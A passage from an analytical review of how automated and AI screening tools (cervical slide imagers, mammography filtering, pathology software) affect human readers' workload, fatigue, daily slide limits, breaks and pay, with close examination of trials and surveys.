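Times from laboratory test sets are a poor substitute for any of these measurements. In one experiment described in *ESR Essentials*, a set of recommendations from the European Society of Breast Imaging, readers took 146 or 149 seconds per mammogram, depending on whether they had AI support. That is more than three times the Norwegian mean of 41 seconds. Readers in an experiment may have to mark and score each suspicious area, and test sets contain many more cancers. If this extra work adds about the same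 time to every exam, it will shrink the relative difference between easy and hard exams, and the formula will overestimate the saving in a clinic.

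## What has pathology learned from automated slide screening?

Cervical screening laboratories had to decide what to do with saved reading time long before radiology departments did. Machines that could clear slides without a human reader arrived in the late 1990s, and from 2003 others directed readers to the most suspicious parts of each slide. Many laboratories were attracted by the prospect of each reader getting through more slides a day, and American regulators then had to work out what the daily limit should be.

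In a Pap test, a clinician collects cells from the cervix and a laboratory puts them on a glass slide. A cytotechnologist searches the slide under a microscope for cancer cells or changes that could lead to cancer. A slide may hold from 5,000 to 100,000 cells, and on most slides they are all harmless.

### Clearing slides or choosing fields

The first design removes whole slides, so it is filtering in the same sense as in mammography. AutoPap, later sold as FocalPoint, began as a check on slides that people had called negative. Its maker, NeoPath, then asked the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to let the machine clear slides that nobody had read. An FDA advisory panel rejected the idea in September 1996, and NeoPath came back with data on about 31,500 slides, according to Citeline's *In Brief*. The Gray Sheet's *NeoPath AutoPap Automated Pap Smear Analyzer Recommended for Primary Screening*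 reported that the panel then voted 8–0 in favour.

FocalPoint scans each slide and estimates how likely it is to be abnormal. The laboratory can archive the least suspicious slides, a group called No Further Review, without anyone looking at them. AACC's *BD FocalPoint Slide Profiler* explains that the machine divides the rest into five groups by risk, so the cytotechnologist knows how suspicious a slide is before reading it.

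The second design, the ThinPrep Imaging System, still has a cytotechnologist look at every slide but shortens the search. According to its manufacturer, Hologic (2021), a processor scans the slide, picks out cells by features such as the darkness of their nuclei, and stores the coordinates of 22 fields, each the small area visible through the microscope at one time. An automated microscope then moves the slide from field to field while the cytotechnologist looks. If all 22 fields seem normal, the cytotechnologist can report the slide as negative without seeing the rest. If any field contains something abnormal, the cytotechnologist has to search the whole slide. FocalPoint later added a guided version that shows ten fields per slide, according to Gagnon (2012), in *Introduction to Semi-Automated Cytology Workload*.

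ThinPrep's design does something similar to filtering, but within each slide. A person still looks at part of every slide, going from one suspicious spot to the next without the stretches of ordinary cells that readers used to view in between.

*MAVARIC* (Kitchener, Blanks and colleagues, 2011), a British randomised trial, tested both machines. A large Manchester laboratory read some slides only manually and others both manually and with a machine's help. Most slides came from routine screening, with a small number of abnormal samples added. Machine-assisted reading was 60% to 80% more productive, but its sensitivity for moderate or worse precancer was 6.3 percentage points lower, or 8% lower in relative terms. By those figures, manual reading found about 79% of the cases and assisted reading about 73%.

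Had the laboratory archived the No Further Review slides unread, it would have missed under 1% of the precancers and cancers in routine samples. This is far less disease than the assisted readers missed, even though a person looked at every slide in their group. The No Further Review slides were the easiest ones, and the assisted readers had to deal with all the rest.

Kitchener and colleagues saw no justification for introducing assisted reading, but thought No Further Review deserved more consideration as a way of saving staff time. The trial was a good test of the machine's choices, but people also read the No Further Review slides manually, so it did not test how readers would cope with a list that excluded those slides.

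### Three readers at three speeds

The best evidence on daily workload comes from an Indianapolis laboratory that used ThinPrep for all its Pap tests. In *Increasing Cytotechnologist Workload Above 100 Slides Per Day Using the ThinPrep Imaging*, Elsheikh, Kirkpatrick and colleagues (2010) followed three cytotechnologists through 9,667 ordinary slides over eight weeks. The cytotechnologists worked at their usual speed for three weeks, then as fast as they felt was safe for another three. For the last two weeks, the researchers asked them to try for about 15% more than that. Colleagues rescreened every slide.

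A second study, led by Levi, used the same design with three readers and FocalPoint's guided version. *Productivity and Quality Assurance in the Era of Automated Screening Task Force* (Elsheikh, 2012) gives its results. The table compares the first and last phases of both studies.

| | ThinPrep, usual speed | ThinPrep, fastest | FocalPoint, usual speed | FocalPoint, fastest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
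| Slides per day | 88 | 119 | 77 | 114 |
| Minutes per slide | 5.0 | 3.7 | 5.5 | 3.7 |
| Slides searched in full | 25% | 20% | 38% | 19% |
| Slides called abnormal | 10.4% | 8.3% | 15.5% | 10.5% |

In both laboratories, readers who sped up searched fewer slides in full and reported fewer abnormalities, although they weren't working longer days. The Indianapolis readers screened for 6.7 hours a day in the last phase, down from 7.3, because they ran out of slides before the shift ended. Hurrying is therefore a better explanation for the drop than long hours.

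One of the ThinPrep figures needs correcting. The researchers' summary lists 300 abnormal slides among the 3,107 in the last phase, which would be 9.7%, not 8.3%. The three readers' counts add up to 267, or 8.6%. If 267 is right, the fall from 10.4% is still unlikely to be chance (p is about 0.02), though the evidence is weaker than the published p-value of less than 0.001 implies. If 300 is right, the rate hardly fell. The readers' counts seem more trustworthy because they match the percentages given for each reader and because the middle phase's rate, 9.2%, falls between 10.4% and 8.6%.

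The findings that the faster readers stopped reporting were mostly "atypical" cells, the mildest category, which fell from 6.7% of slides to 4.9%. The laboratory tested the women with atypical slides for human papillomavirus (HPV), which causes nearly all cervical cancer, and the share with the virus rose from 48% to 59%. Elsheikh and colleagues' readers had apparently raised their threshold for calling cells atypical. In interviews afterwards, they said they had begun to treat minor changes as normal.

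Multiplying the published rates makes the main result look more reassuring. About four-fifths of the drop in atypical slides was among HPV-negative women, so most of the women affected were at low risk. High-grade precancer fell from 0.9% of slides to 0.7%, which could easily be chance. Rescreening by colleagues found 11 missed abnormalities in the first phase and 21 in the last, which could also be chance (p = 0.08). But one earlier estimate is that rescreening catches only about 30% of missed abnormalities, so the true numbers may have been about three times as high.

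In the interviews, readers also described strain. Two readers used timers to keep up their pace. They stopped sharing difficult cases with colleagues because it took too long. Some screened so many slides that they occasionally couldn't tell whether the yeast they remembered was on the current slide or one from two slides earlier. They needed frequent rests, became unfriendly to coworkers, felt guilty about the patients and said they could not keep up these speeds routinely.

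The study had only six readers, and the fast phase always came last. Elsheikh acknowledges that readers might have adapted with more time or feedback, but points out that two laboratories with different machines got similar results. Elsheikh also summarises a comparison of earlier studies, which suggests that workload made no difference to accuracy below 60 slides a day. Between 60 and 103 slides, readers with an imaging machine found more high-grade disease than manual readers did, but above 103 they lost that advantage.

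In the studies that Elsheikh reviewed, most missed abnormalities were visible in at least one of the fields that the machine had shown the reader, so the reader had looked at the right spot and moved on. Similarly, in the mammography experiments described earlier, readers late in a session still found the suspicious areas but spent less time deciding about them. Software that takes over the search can't protect against mistakes in judging what the reader has been shown, and it may make them more common if it encourages readers to go faster.

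### How many slides is one slide?

American limits on daily slides followed a November 1987 Wall Street Journal report on "Pap mills" that gave screeners an incentive to rush. Some laboratories had paid by the case or set quotas of more than 200 slides a day, all read manually (Paxton, 2010, *Cytology screening limits, by the numbers*). Congress responded with a 1988 law on laboratory standards, and the rules under it set a maximum of 100 slides a day, read over at least eight hours. A reader who screens for four hours may read at most 50.

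Gutierrez (2016), in *Cytology Workload Issues*, an FDA presentation, attributes the number 100 to expert consensus. The pathologist Ann Moriarty told Paxton that the original numbers "were just decided upon without any scientific backing."

The FDA set higher limits for the imaging machines. As Gagnon recounts, it approved ThinPrep in 2003 with a maximum of 200 slides a day and guided FocalPoint in 2008 with 170. These limits came from the manufacturers' trials, in which most readers screened for only part of the day. One ThinPrep reader averaged 4.2 hours of screening and must have read about 121 slides a day, but the researchers scaled that pace up to 230 slides in eight hours. At the site where readers screened for most of the day, 7.8 hours on average, they read 109 slides a day. None of the FocalPoint readers with published data worked more than five hours.

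Scaling up like this assumes that a reader is as fast and careful in the eighth hour as in the first. It also leaves little time to examine each slide. Elsheikh estimates that handling a slide takes 48 seconds and the computer work another 43. A reader who screens 200 slides in eight hours has 144 seconds per slide, which leaves 53 seconds for 22 fields, or 2.4 seconds per field. At 100 slides a day, the reader would have almost nine seconds per field.

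The labels also gave no rule for counting a slide that needed both a review of the selected fields and a full search. Government inspectors and inspectors from the College of American Pathologists counted these slides differently. In July 2010 the FDA specified that a slide counts as half if the reader looks only at the selected fields, one if it gets only a full manual search, and one and a half if it gets both. The total may not exceed 100 in a day of at least eight hours.

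If a share f of the machine-selected slides needs a full search as well, the average slide counts as 0.5 + f. The most slides a reader may screen is then

100 / (0.5 + f)

The limit is 143 slides for a reader who does a full search on one slide in five. The next table shows how the limit changed for a reader with that mix.

| Rule | Slides allowed per day |
|---|---|
| Manual reading, rules under the 1988 law | 100 |
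| ThinPrep label, 2003 | 200 |
| Guided FocalPoint label, 2008 | 170 |
| FDA counting method, 2010 | 143 |
| American Society of Cytopathology advice, 2011 | 100 |

The FDA presented the change as a clarification, but it cut the daily limit sharply for many readers. It also has the awkward side effect that a laboratory can screen more slides by searching fewer of them in full, because a slide with a full search uses up three times as much of the daily allowance as one without. If the share of slides searched in full falls from 25% to 20%, the limit rises from 133 slides to 143. Skipping full searches was one of the main ways the Indianapolis readers gained speed.

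A task force set up by the American Society of Cytopathology in 2009 recommended in September 2011 that laboratories fully search at least 15% of slides, or twice their rate of abnormal slides if that is higher. It also recommended an average workload of no more than 70 slides a day, by the FDA's method of counting, and no more than seven hours of Pap test screening in an eight-hour shift. Elsheikh, Austin and colleagues later published these recommendations in *American society of cytopathology workload recommendations for automated pap test screening* (2013). In *Workload Recommendation On Automated Pap Test Screening* (2012), Roberson told a federal advisory committee that the cytotechnologists' society agreed that 100 slides a day was too high.

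The Indianapolis readers' fastest pace was within the federal limit, which works out at 12.5 counted slides an hour. The three readers averaged about 9.1 an hour at their usual speed and 11.4 at their fastest. The society's advice, 70 slides in seven hours, comes to ten an hour, which is between those two speeds. A federal limit that allows the pace at which readers began to overlook abnormalities is not much of a safeguard, though three readers are a weak basis for choosing a better one.

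#### Limits in practice

The limit of 100 slides was never meant to be the normal workload. A supervisor must set a personal limit for each reader based on performance and review it every six months, and the FDA warned laboratories not to treat the maximum as a target. But Robert Bredt, who inspected laboratories, told Paxton that 95% to 99% of cytotechnologists had their personal limit set at the maximum. He had also never seen a laboratory discover on its own that someone had exceeded the limit. The paperwork recorded slides per day, but nobody had calculated how many slides were allowed for the hours actually spent screening.

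Some readers and directors think the limits are too strict. Bredt mentions pathologists who believe certain cytotechnologists do better at higher volumes because they get into a rhythm. The Indianapolis readers similarly avoided other types of specimen for fear of losing momentum, but their momentum came with fewer abnormal findings.

In 2016 Gutierrez described a different approach, based on timings of 102 cytotechnologists by the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. The imaging machine would count slides using weights based on each reader's own recent speed, so a fast reader would have a higher slide limit than a slow one. But a reader who starts to rush would also be allowed to read more, unless someone checks accuracy at the same time. The proposal could limit this by keeping each person's weights within the middle range of the timings.

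States can set stricter limits than the federal government. New York allows 80 gynaecological slides a day, or up to 96 for an experienced reader with the director's approval. In August 2026, the New York State Department of Health's *Specialty Requirements by Category* (2026) proposed removing the exception for experienced readers and raising the limit to 100 for any reader who spends eight hours examining slides.

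### Rest away from the microscope

The American Society of Cytopathology also recommended requiring at least two paid 15-minute breaks and a 30-minute lunch in an eight-hour shift. For a four-hour shift, CAP Today reports the recommendation as one 15-minute break and a 15-minute lunch. Readers may not use this time for data entry, quality checks or other specimens.

This definition of a break comes partly from 1997 guidance by the British Society for Clinical Cytology, which Elsheikh cites for the principle that breaks are for mental and muscular rest, so a reader can't work through them. Elsheikh also cites a 2003 publication of the NHS cervical screening programme, among other sources, for the claim that most cytotechnologists become less accurate after four hours. Four hours is much longer than the half hour in which most of the vigilance decrement appears in laboratory tasks.

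The evidence for breaks is weaker than the evidence for fewer slides. The Indianapolis and FocalPoint studies changed how fast people read but not how often they rested. The fast readers might have found more with a break every hour, but nobody tested this.

### The same count for newer AI

In 2024 the FDA authorised the Genius system, a successor to ThinPrep's imager that uses a neural network. It scans the slide and shows the reader a gallery of small images, with up to six cells or clusters in each of five rows and six more per row on request. The reader must look through the whole gallery and can move around the full digital slide. FDA's *Evaluation of Automatic Class III Designation for Genius Digital Diagnostics System* still counts each review as half a slide, so a reader may review 200 a day.

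On the same slides, sensitivity for high-grade precancer or cancer rose from 77.9% with ThinPrep's imager to 81.5% with its successor, Genius, but specificity fell from 96.6% to 94.8%. Part of the gain in sensitivity may therefore come from readers being more willing to call a slide abnormal.

Hologic also timed 12 cytologists, whose median times ranged from 46 to 148 seconds per case. The FDA found almost no relation between a reader's speed and sensitivity. This is compatible with the Indianapolis study because the FDA compared naturally fast readers with naturally slow ones, whereas Elsheikh and colleagues asked the same people to speed up. Someone comfortable at 46 seconds per case may be more accurate at that speed than someone who needs 148.

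The test also differed from ordinary screening. More than a third of the slides were abnormal, compared with about a tenth in Indianapolis, and the readers did the work alongside other duties. The timings therefore don't show what happens after six hours of reviewing galleries under a limit that allows an average of 144 seconds for each.

### Pathologists reading tissue

Cytotechnologists look at loose cells and pass anything suspicious to a pathologist. Pathologists also read tissue, such as biopsies and organs removed in surgery, but fatigue in this work has been studied far less than fatigue in radiology. The 2014 review *Human Factors and Human-Computer Considerations in Teleradiology and Telepathology* covers the experiments on radiologists before and after a day's work, but reports that nobody had yet studied fatigue in pathologists reading digital slides. Its author, Elizabeth Krupinski,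 thought fatigue was very likely once pathologists spent most of the day at a screen.

The American slide limit also doesn't help much here, because it counts cytology slides but not tissue slides. A simple count would be hard to apply anyway. The same review describes a study in which four bowel pathologists were filmed working through 41 cases. Cases took seven minutes on average but ranged from one minute to 56, so a list of ten might take an hour or a full day.

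The pathologists spent about 66% of their time looking at slides and 22% dictating. Paperwork, notes and computer work took up much of the rest, and these activities overlapped. Anyone measuring errors against workload would have to choose whether to count slides, cases or hours, and the choice could easily change the result.

Differences in case difficulty make it harder to apply lessons from cytology to other pathology work. A Pap slide is a fairly standard unit of work, so 119 slides a day is clearly a faster pace than 88. But a pathologist who reports fewer cases than a colleague may have received the difficult ones, and a study that ignored this could find more errors at low volume.

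### Sorting biopsies

Software could in principle do for biopsies what FocalPoint does for Pap slides, archiving the normal ones or moving them to the bottom of the pile. Paige Prostate, the first AI product that the FDA authorised for finding suspicious areas on prostate biopsies, instead marks the spot most likely to contain cancer so that the pathologist can look again if the first review missed it. The FDA describes it as an adjunct to the pathologist's own reading. The pathologist still reads every slide and looks at some of them twice.

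Innolitics' *Paige Prostate* summarises the reader study, in which 16 pathologists assessed 527 slides, 356 of them benign, with and without the software. The main outcome was the change in sensitivity and specificity, so the study was not designed to test whether pathologists would save time or tire less if they did not have to read the benign slides.

Software can also remove many benign slides without reducing the number of patients a pathologist must report on. A prostate biopsy usually yields many thin cores of tissue spread over several slides. If software clears all but one of a man's slides, the pathologist still has to open the case, read the patient's history and write the report. A large-bowel biopsy without a tumour may still show inflammation or infection, so software that recognises only cancer could not safely clear it as normal.

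As with mammograms, the share of time saved would be smaller than the share of cases cleared, and the gap could be large because case times vary widely. Suppose a bowel pathologist has 40 cases averaging seven minutes, and software clears 16 normal ones that would have taken two minutes each. The list is 40% shorter, but the pathologist saves only 32 of 280 minutes, or 11%. The remaining 24 cases average more than ten minutes. These times are invented, apart from the seven-minute average.

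Pathologists seem to hope for more modest relief. Drogt, Milota and colleagues (2024), in *The Promise of AI for Image-Driven Medicine*, interviewed seven pathologists and ten radiologists at a Dutch hospital in 2020 and 2021. The pathologists already had software that counted dividing cells in tumours, a tedious task whose result they could check by hand. Software to screen lymph nodes for spreading cancer was still in research. Both take over a tedious part of a case but leave the case on the pathologist's list. That could reduce monotony without filling the day with harder cases, provided that checking the software's work doesn't become tedious too. The hospital's radiologists already had that problem. Their software for finding blood clots in the lungs was very accurate, but they still had to verify its results, and some found its alerts disruptive.

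## Has filtering left readers less tired or more tired?

The Indianapolis cytotechnologists described strain after they sped up, but no published study appears to have measured fatigue, cognitive load or burnout in radiologists or pathologists after software removed their easy exams. The evidence people cite on either side comes from other uses of AI.

*Cognitive Workload and Mental Burden in Health Care Professionals Interacting With AI* (Gong, Bang and Lee, 2026) reports the broadest recent search for studies that used an established questionnaire to measure workload or burnout in health professionals working with AI. The search ran to January 2026 and found 21 studies. Thirteen tested software that drafts notes from a doctor's conversation with a patient. Only three concerned imaging, and none of those tested a tool that took exams off a reader's list.

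At a German hospital, software marked suspicious areas on prostate MRI scans. The radiologists' scores on the NASA Task Load Index, a questionnaire about mental demand, time pressure, effort and frustration, did not change significantly. Reading time rose from 15.7 to 23.1 minutes, apparently on the more complex cases. American radiology trainees reported less mental demand with a tool that gave them reference knowledge, but their scores were not published. Twelve residents in Zambia rated their workload as low when software helped them look for pneumonia on chest X-rays, but the study had no control group. Gong and colleagues rated the certainty of this evidence as very low.

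Their search doesn't rule out a relevant study. Of the 309 articles they considered in full, they excluded 277 for incomplete data, and one of those could have been about filtering. But an earlier review, *Effects of artificial intelligence implementation on efficiency in medical imaging* (Wenderott, Krups and colleagues, 2024), had a similar result. Of its 48 studies of imaging AI in real clinical work, 33 measured how long tasks took and only three looked at clinicians' workload.

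Outside imaging, AI's effect on staff depended heavily on what it did. Software that drafted notes roughly halved the odds of burnout (odds ratio 0.47), mostly among doctors who had volunteered to try it early. Software that warned staff of possible sepsis raised their workload score from 43 to 57. Like the note-drafting software, filtering takes work away. But few doctors find paperwork restful, and the easy exams that filtering removes might have given readers a rest.

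### What the filtering trials recorded

AITIC would have been a good opportunity to study reader fatigue, since its software removed almost two-thirds of the exams from the radiologists' filtered list. *Artificial Intelligence in Breast Cancer Screening Programs (AITIC)*, the registry entry on ClinicalTrials.Veeva, states the hypothesis that the software would cut workload by more than half without worsening cancer detection or recall. The hypothesis did not mention the readers' fatigue.

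A questionnaire might not have revealed much anyway, because the unit's radiologists were reading the filtered list on top of their ordinary double reading. Only a department that has stopped reading the easy exams can find out how its readers feel without them.

MASAI's researchers defined workload as the number of screen readings and consensus meetings, according to Hospital Healthcare. MedImaging's *AI supported mammography screening* reports that in an early analysis they counted 46,345 readings with AI and 83,231 without. Neither count measures how tired readers were. The review *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening* recommends that future evaluations report sensitivity, recall and the net number of human readings together, but a programme could report all three and still miss a rise in fatigue.

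In the survey *Impact of lung cancer screening on the workload of radiology professionals*, 34 respondents answered a question about whether AI had changed their workload. Of these, 17 saw no change and 11 saw a reduction. Their software assessed lung nodules on scans that people still read.

### A study that did report less fatigue

Serena Pacilè and colleagues reported lower fatigue with AI in *Evaluation of a Multi-Instant Multimodal Artificial Intelligence System* (Journal of Breast Imaging, 2025). The 25 American radiologists in their experiment read 240 screening exams, 90 of which showed cancer or came from women diagnosed at the next screening round. In each of two sessions, held four weeks apart, they read half of the exams with the software and half without it.

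The software marked suspicious areas, scored them from 1 to 10, and filled in the breast density and the type and location of the abnormality, which the radiologist could correct. Radiologists still read all 240 exams, so the study covers AI assistance but not filtering.

The reported 24% saving in reading time comes from the second session, when exams took 71 seconds with the software and 93 without. In the first session, the saving was 12% (84 seconds against 95). Over both sessions, it was about 18%. The researchers think readers got faster as they learned to use the software.

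The researchers asked the radiologists how tiring each kind of reading was compared with their usual practice. With the software, 79% found the work less tiring than usual, while 92% found it more tiring than usual without the software.

The 92% is odd because the radiologists did not have this software in their usual practice either, so reading without it should have felt about the same if the experiment had resembled an ordinary day. But in the experiment they had to enter a detailed description for every exam, had none of the older detection software common in American clinics, and read a list on which 38% of the women had cancer. The software may have partly relieved a burden that the experiment created. The radiologists also knew when they were using it, and its manufacturer, Therapixel, paid for the study and employed four of the six authors.

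### The Chinese burnout survey

Liu, Ding and colleagues (2024) reported a much less welcome result in *Artificial Intelligence and Radiologist Burnout*. Between May and October 2023, they invited 7,520 radiologists from 1,143 Chinese hospitals to take a survey, and 6,726 answered. About 40% of respondents counted as burned out, meaning they scored high for emotional exhaustion or depersonalisation (a detached attitude towards patients) on the Maslach Burnout Inventory, a standard questionnaire.

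Radiologists who used AI regularly or consistently had 1.20 times the odds of burnout of those who used it infrequently or never (95% confidence interval 1.10 to 1.30). The odds rose with frequency of use (a dose-response relationship). The table gives odds ratios relative to infrequent users and non-users. The top row uses a slightly different statistical model from the other rows.

| Radiologists | Regular AI use | Consistent AI use |
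|---|---|---|
| All | 1.17 | 1.39 |
| Low workload | 1.09 | 1.73 |
| Medium workload | 1.32 | 1.24 |
| High workload | 1.27 | 1.60 |
| Low acceptance of AI | 1.55 | 2.50 |
| High acceptance of AI | 1.10 | 1.30 |

Liu and colleagues' figures only weakly support their conclusion that the association between AI use and burnout was particularly pronounced among radiologists with a high workload. For consistent AI users, the odds ratio was highest in the low-workload group, and the test for an interaction between AI use and workload was not statistically significant. Burnout was most common among AI users with high workloads, but a high workload is exhausting with or without AI.

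The difference for radiologists as a whole is also smaller than one might infer from the published odds ratio of 1.20. Before any adjustment, 42.9% of AI users and 37.3% of non-users were burned out. After the researchers weighted the two groups to make them more alike, the figures were 40.9% and 38.6%, which give an odds ratio of about 1.10. The published ratio comes from a model that adjusts again for the characteristics used in the weighting.

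Weighting did not make the groups fully alike, either. Before weighting, the typical AI user worked 45 hours a week and read 131 images a day, compared with 40 hours and 100 images for the others. After weighting, AI users still worked slightly longer (44 hours against 42) and read more (120 images against 112). Busy departments have the most reason to buy AI and use it all day, so burnout could rise with AI use even if the software tired nobody. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that burnout may have led to the adoption of AI rather than resulted from it, and a survey that questions people only once can't show which came first.

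Attitudes toward AI present a similar problem. Radiologists who disliked AI may have found it more exhausting, but already exhausted people may also be quicker to dislike new software.

A bigger limitation for filtering is that Liu and colleagues asked only how often radiologists had used AI "for image interpretation". Most such software assists a person who still reads the exam, and it can add work. For *Anticipating artificial intelligence in mammography screening* (2023), Högberg, Larsson and Lång surveyed 47 Swedish breast radiologists in 2021. One wrote that having to go back and assess the AI's marks on harmless findings had slowed the work and led to "more exhaustion". Filtering avoids these interruptions for the exams it removes, because nobody opens them.

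Another Chinese survey, by Fang and colleagues, found the opposite. According to Parikh and Lexa's review, radiologists at 68 public hospitals who had used AI for longer had *less* burnout. But duration of use is different from frequency, and radiologists who found AI exhausting may have stopped using it, leaving mainly satisfied long-term users. Parikh and Lexa conclude that the data are too limited and contradictory to show whether AI reduces burnout. Can and Nawabi (2026), in *Between automation and alienation*, cite Fang and colleagues for a link between frequent AI use and *more* burnout, but that was Liu and colleagues' finding.

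### Does the argument for more fatigue hold?

Without direct measurements, the best one can do is check the steps in each argument. The claim that filtering wears readers out has three premises:

- The remaining exams are harder than the removed ones.
- An hour of harder exams is more tiring than an hour of mixed ones.
- Readers spend as many hours reading as before.

The exams left after filtering seem to be harder on average, at least in breast screening, although many are still fairly easy. Both the reading times from the German study *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* and the pattern of radiologists' false alarms suggest this.

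An hour of harder exams is plausibly more tiring, but there is little evidence for this. Radiologists found fewer polyps as they read more colon scans, but those scans differ from mammograms in many ways besides difficulty. The American radiologists in the Pacilè experiment found a list with many abnormal exams more tiring than their usual work when they read it without AI. This is one of the few fatigue ratings from such a list, but the experiment's extra data entry could explain the added fatigue.

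Specialists such as Nash and colleagues and Parikh and Lexa raise this concern but have not measured it. Can and Nawabi warn against eliminating "restorative low-load intervals", but the only source they cite there is a survey of burnout among British interventional radiologists, who perform image-guided procedures, not a study of whether easy exams restore readers.

Whether readers keep working the same hours depends on their department, not on the software. They seem likely to do so where staff are short and exams are waiting, but the trials did not establish this. Of the three premises in the argument for more fatigue, one is therefore well supported, one is mostly conjecture, and the third, that hours stay the same, depends on what managers decide.

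### Does the argument for relief hold?

The hopeful argument also has three premises:

- Reading easy exams tires people.
- Removing those exams saves a useful amount of time.
- Readers get at least some of that time back.

Researchers have not measured how tiring easy or hard exams are. But the argument that filtering reduces fatigue assumes only that easy exams take some effort, and it would be surprising if searching a normal mammogram took none. The argument is weaker if it depends on boredom causing missed cancers, because English readers showed no significant loss of detection over 200 mostly normal mammograms.

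The evidence that filtering saves time is stronger than the evidence about fatigue. At the German reading speeds, filtering would cut the time spent reading mammograms by about 44%, although extra recalls could use up much of the time saved.

That may still be a small part of a radiologist's week. In the Norwegian figures from Hovda and colleagues, reading screening mammograms takes up an average of 9% of radiologists' work, ranging from 5% to 21% across centres. Saving 44% of that average would free about 4% of working time, or less than an hour and a half in a 35-hour week. If a breast radiologist is exhausted by Friday, the main cause is probably something other than reading screening mammograms. Filtering could matter far more, for better or worse, to someone who reads chest X-rays all day.

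The two arguments are compatible, because easy exams can be tiring but still less tiring than hard ones. In that case, removing the easy exams reduces fatigue if readers get the time back, and increases it if the department fills all of that time with harder exams.

### What happens to the saved time

A simple model shows how much the use of that time matters. Suppose that fatigue adds up minute by minute. Let q be how tiring a minute of easy exams is compared with a minute of the remaining ones, and suppose the software removes S minutes of easy reading. If the department fills a share r of those minutes with exams like the remaining ones, the change in the reader's total fatigue is

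S × (r − q)

Filtering leaves the reader more tired if the share of saved time refilled with difficult exams is larger than the ratio of fatigue per minute on easy exams to fatigue per minute on difficult ones. For example, if easy exams are half as tiring per minute, a department can refill up to half of the saved time before the reader is more tired than before.

In the German example, 100 mammograms take 85 minutes, and filtering removes 37 of those minutes. The next table assumes that q is 0.5.

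| Use of the saved 37 minutes | Exams read | Minutes of reading | Seconds per exam | Change in total fatigue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop early | 43 | 48 | 67 | 28% less |
| Refill half of the time | 60 | 67 | 67 | None |
| Refill all of the time | 76 | 85 | 67 | 28% more |
| Take longer over each exam | 43 | 85 | 119 | Unknown |

The same software could therefore leave the same reader clearly more or clearly less tired. If easy exams restored the reader's energy, q would be negative, and even stopping early would leave the reader more tired than before. But the claim that easy exams restore energy is much stronger than the claim that they are less demanding.

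The value of 0.5 is invented, and real fatigue probably doesn't add up so simply. A minute's pause between two difficult exams may do more good than a minute at the end of the session. The model also leaves out what people do after they stop reading.

Taking longer over each exam is the hardest option to assess. Readers would have almost two minutes per mammogram and could spend some of that time looking away from the screen. But if they spent all of it searching the image, they might be just as tired as if they had read more exams. Rushing increased misses in a small experiment with CT scans, but that does not mean readers would be more accurate or less tired if they had far more time than they normally take.

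#### Where the time seems to go

Departments may use the time saved for other kinds of work. Denmark's capital region introduced AI into live breast screening in November 2021. The software sends about 70% of mammograms to one reader instead of two, which reduced the reading workload by about a third, according to RSNA's *AI Screening Assistance Could Safely Alleviate a Third of Radiologists Mammography Workload*. Andreas Lauritzen, who helped analyse the results, said this frees radiologists to focus on high-risk screenings and on diagnostic tests for women called back. He was describing the purpose of the change rather than measured use of the time.

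For a breast radiologist, that could mean swapping quiet reading for a busier clinic. The Swedish radiologist who complained about the AI's marks also said that clinics with ultrasound exams and biopsies are often full of worried patients, and that "working whole days like that would be hard." Reading screening mammograms may be a break from the clinic. If so, filtering could make the week more tiring even if the filtered list was no more tiring than the old one.

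In the same survey, however, radiologists who struggled to find time for screen reading tended to be more positive about AI (a correlation of 0.37), possibly because they would be relieved to catch up. But only six of the 47 respondents preferred to use AI for triage and two as a stand-alone reader, while 21 wanted it to replace one of the two human readers.

Growing demand can also use up the time that filtering saves. *A novel statistical framework for quantifying risks and benefits of AI automation* cites a study in which the billed workload of American academic radiologists rose by 60% between 2008 and 2020, or about 4% a year. At that rate, a year's growth would take up the 4% of working time that filtering might free for a Norwegian breast radiologist. The comparison is rough, since billed work is not the same as hours and the two countries differ. Still, Parikh and Lexa have reason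 to warn that AI may only postpone the problem if the workload remains above what a radiologist can handle.

Can and Nawabi worry that managers will turn efficiency gains into higher productivity targets. They also write that studies suggest the gains will go mostly to institutions and investors rather than to employed clinicians, but the article they cite is an opinion piece. Parikh and Lexa describe a survey of 675 members of the European Society of Radiology in which 51% expected AI to reduce their reporting workload and 49% expected AI to increase it.

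### Pay per exam

Radiologists who are paid by the exam may take on more exams to replace the ones AI removes. In many American practices, salary depends partly on relative value units, which are points for each exam a radiologist reports. Parikh and Lexa note that these points do not account for the complexity of a case. A CT scan earns more points than an X-ray, but a difficult mammogram earns no more than an easy one of the same type.

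This system works tolerably well as long as quick and slow exams balance out, but filtering removes the quick ones. At the German reading speeds, a radiologist reads about 71 mammograms an hour on an ordinary list and 54 on a filtered one, so pay per hour would fall by 24%. It would fall by 43% if the remaining exams took three times as long as the easy ones, as in the earlier illustration with 30 and 90 seconds.

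The radiologist with the German times could earn as much as before by reading the remaining exams about 30% faster or by reading for longer. Earning the fee for 100 mammograms would take 112 minutes instead of 85. Stopping early is the use of the saved time most likely to reduce fatigue, but it would also reduce the radiologist's pay the most. Reading 43 exams instead of 100 would mean 57% less pay for 44% less reading time.

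A practice could avoid this by paying about 31% more for each remaining mammogram, which would restore the old hourly rate. The right increase would depend on the software, because when a system clears more exams, the remaining ones usually take longer to read on average. The practice would also have to fund the increase, and its revenue may fall if insurers refuse to pay the full fee for exams that no radiologist has read.

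Radiologists who share a list and are paid per exam already have a reason to pick the quick cases and leave the slow ones to colleagues. Filtering might make the division of work fairer by removing many of the quick cases, but it could also increase competition for those that remain.

Radiologists on a fixed salary don't face the same loss of income. But if their department judges them by how many exams they report per hour, filtering will make them look slower, and they may feel similar pressure to hurry.

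## How can reading be organised when mostly harder exams remain?

A department that filters exams still decides when its readers rest, what else goes on their lists, how much they may read and how managers count the work. Specialists have made proposals on all four, but apparently nobody has tried any of them on a filtered list. The evidence comes from ordinary lists, laboratory test sets and airport security, where screeners also search X-ray images for rare targets.

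### Fixed or self-chosen breaks

European rules require airport screeners to stop looking at X-ray images after 20 minutes, either to rest for ten minutes or to do another task. Buser, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2020), in *Why stop after 20 minutes?*, compared screeners who took such breaks during a simulated 60-minute session with others who worked without breaks. Detection did not fall in either group, but the screeners who took breaks felt less distress.

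Few experiments compare fixed breaks with self-chosen ones. Chavaillaz, Schwaninger and colleagues (2019), in *Work design for airport security officers*, had 72 students look for guns and knives in baggage images for an hour. Some took two five-minute breaks, some took two ten-minute breaks, and the rest took breaks whenever they liked. All three groups performed equally well. This is weak evidence about specialists, because the participants were students and worked for only an hour.

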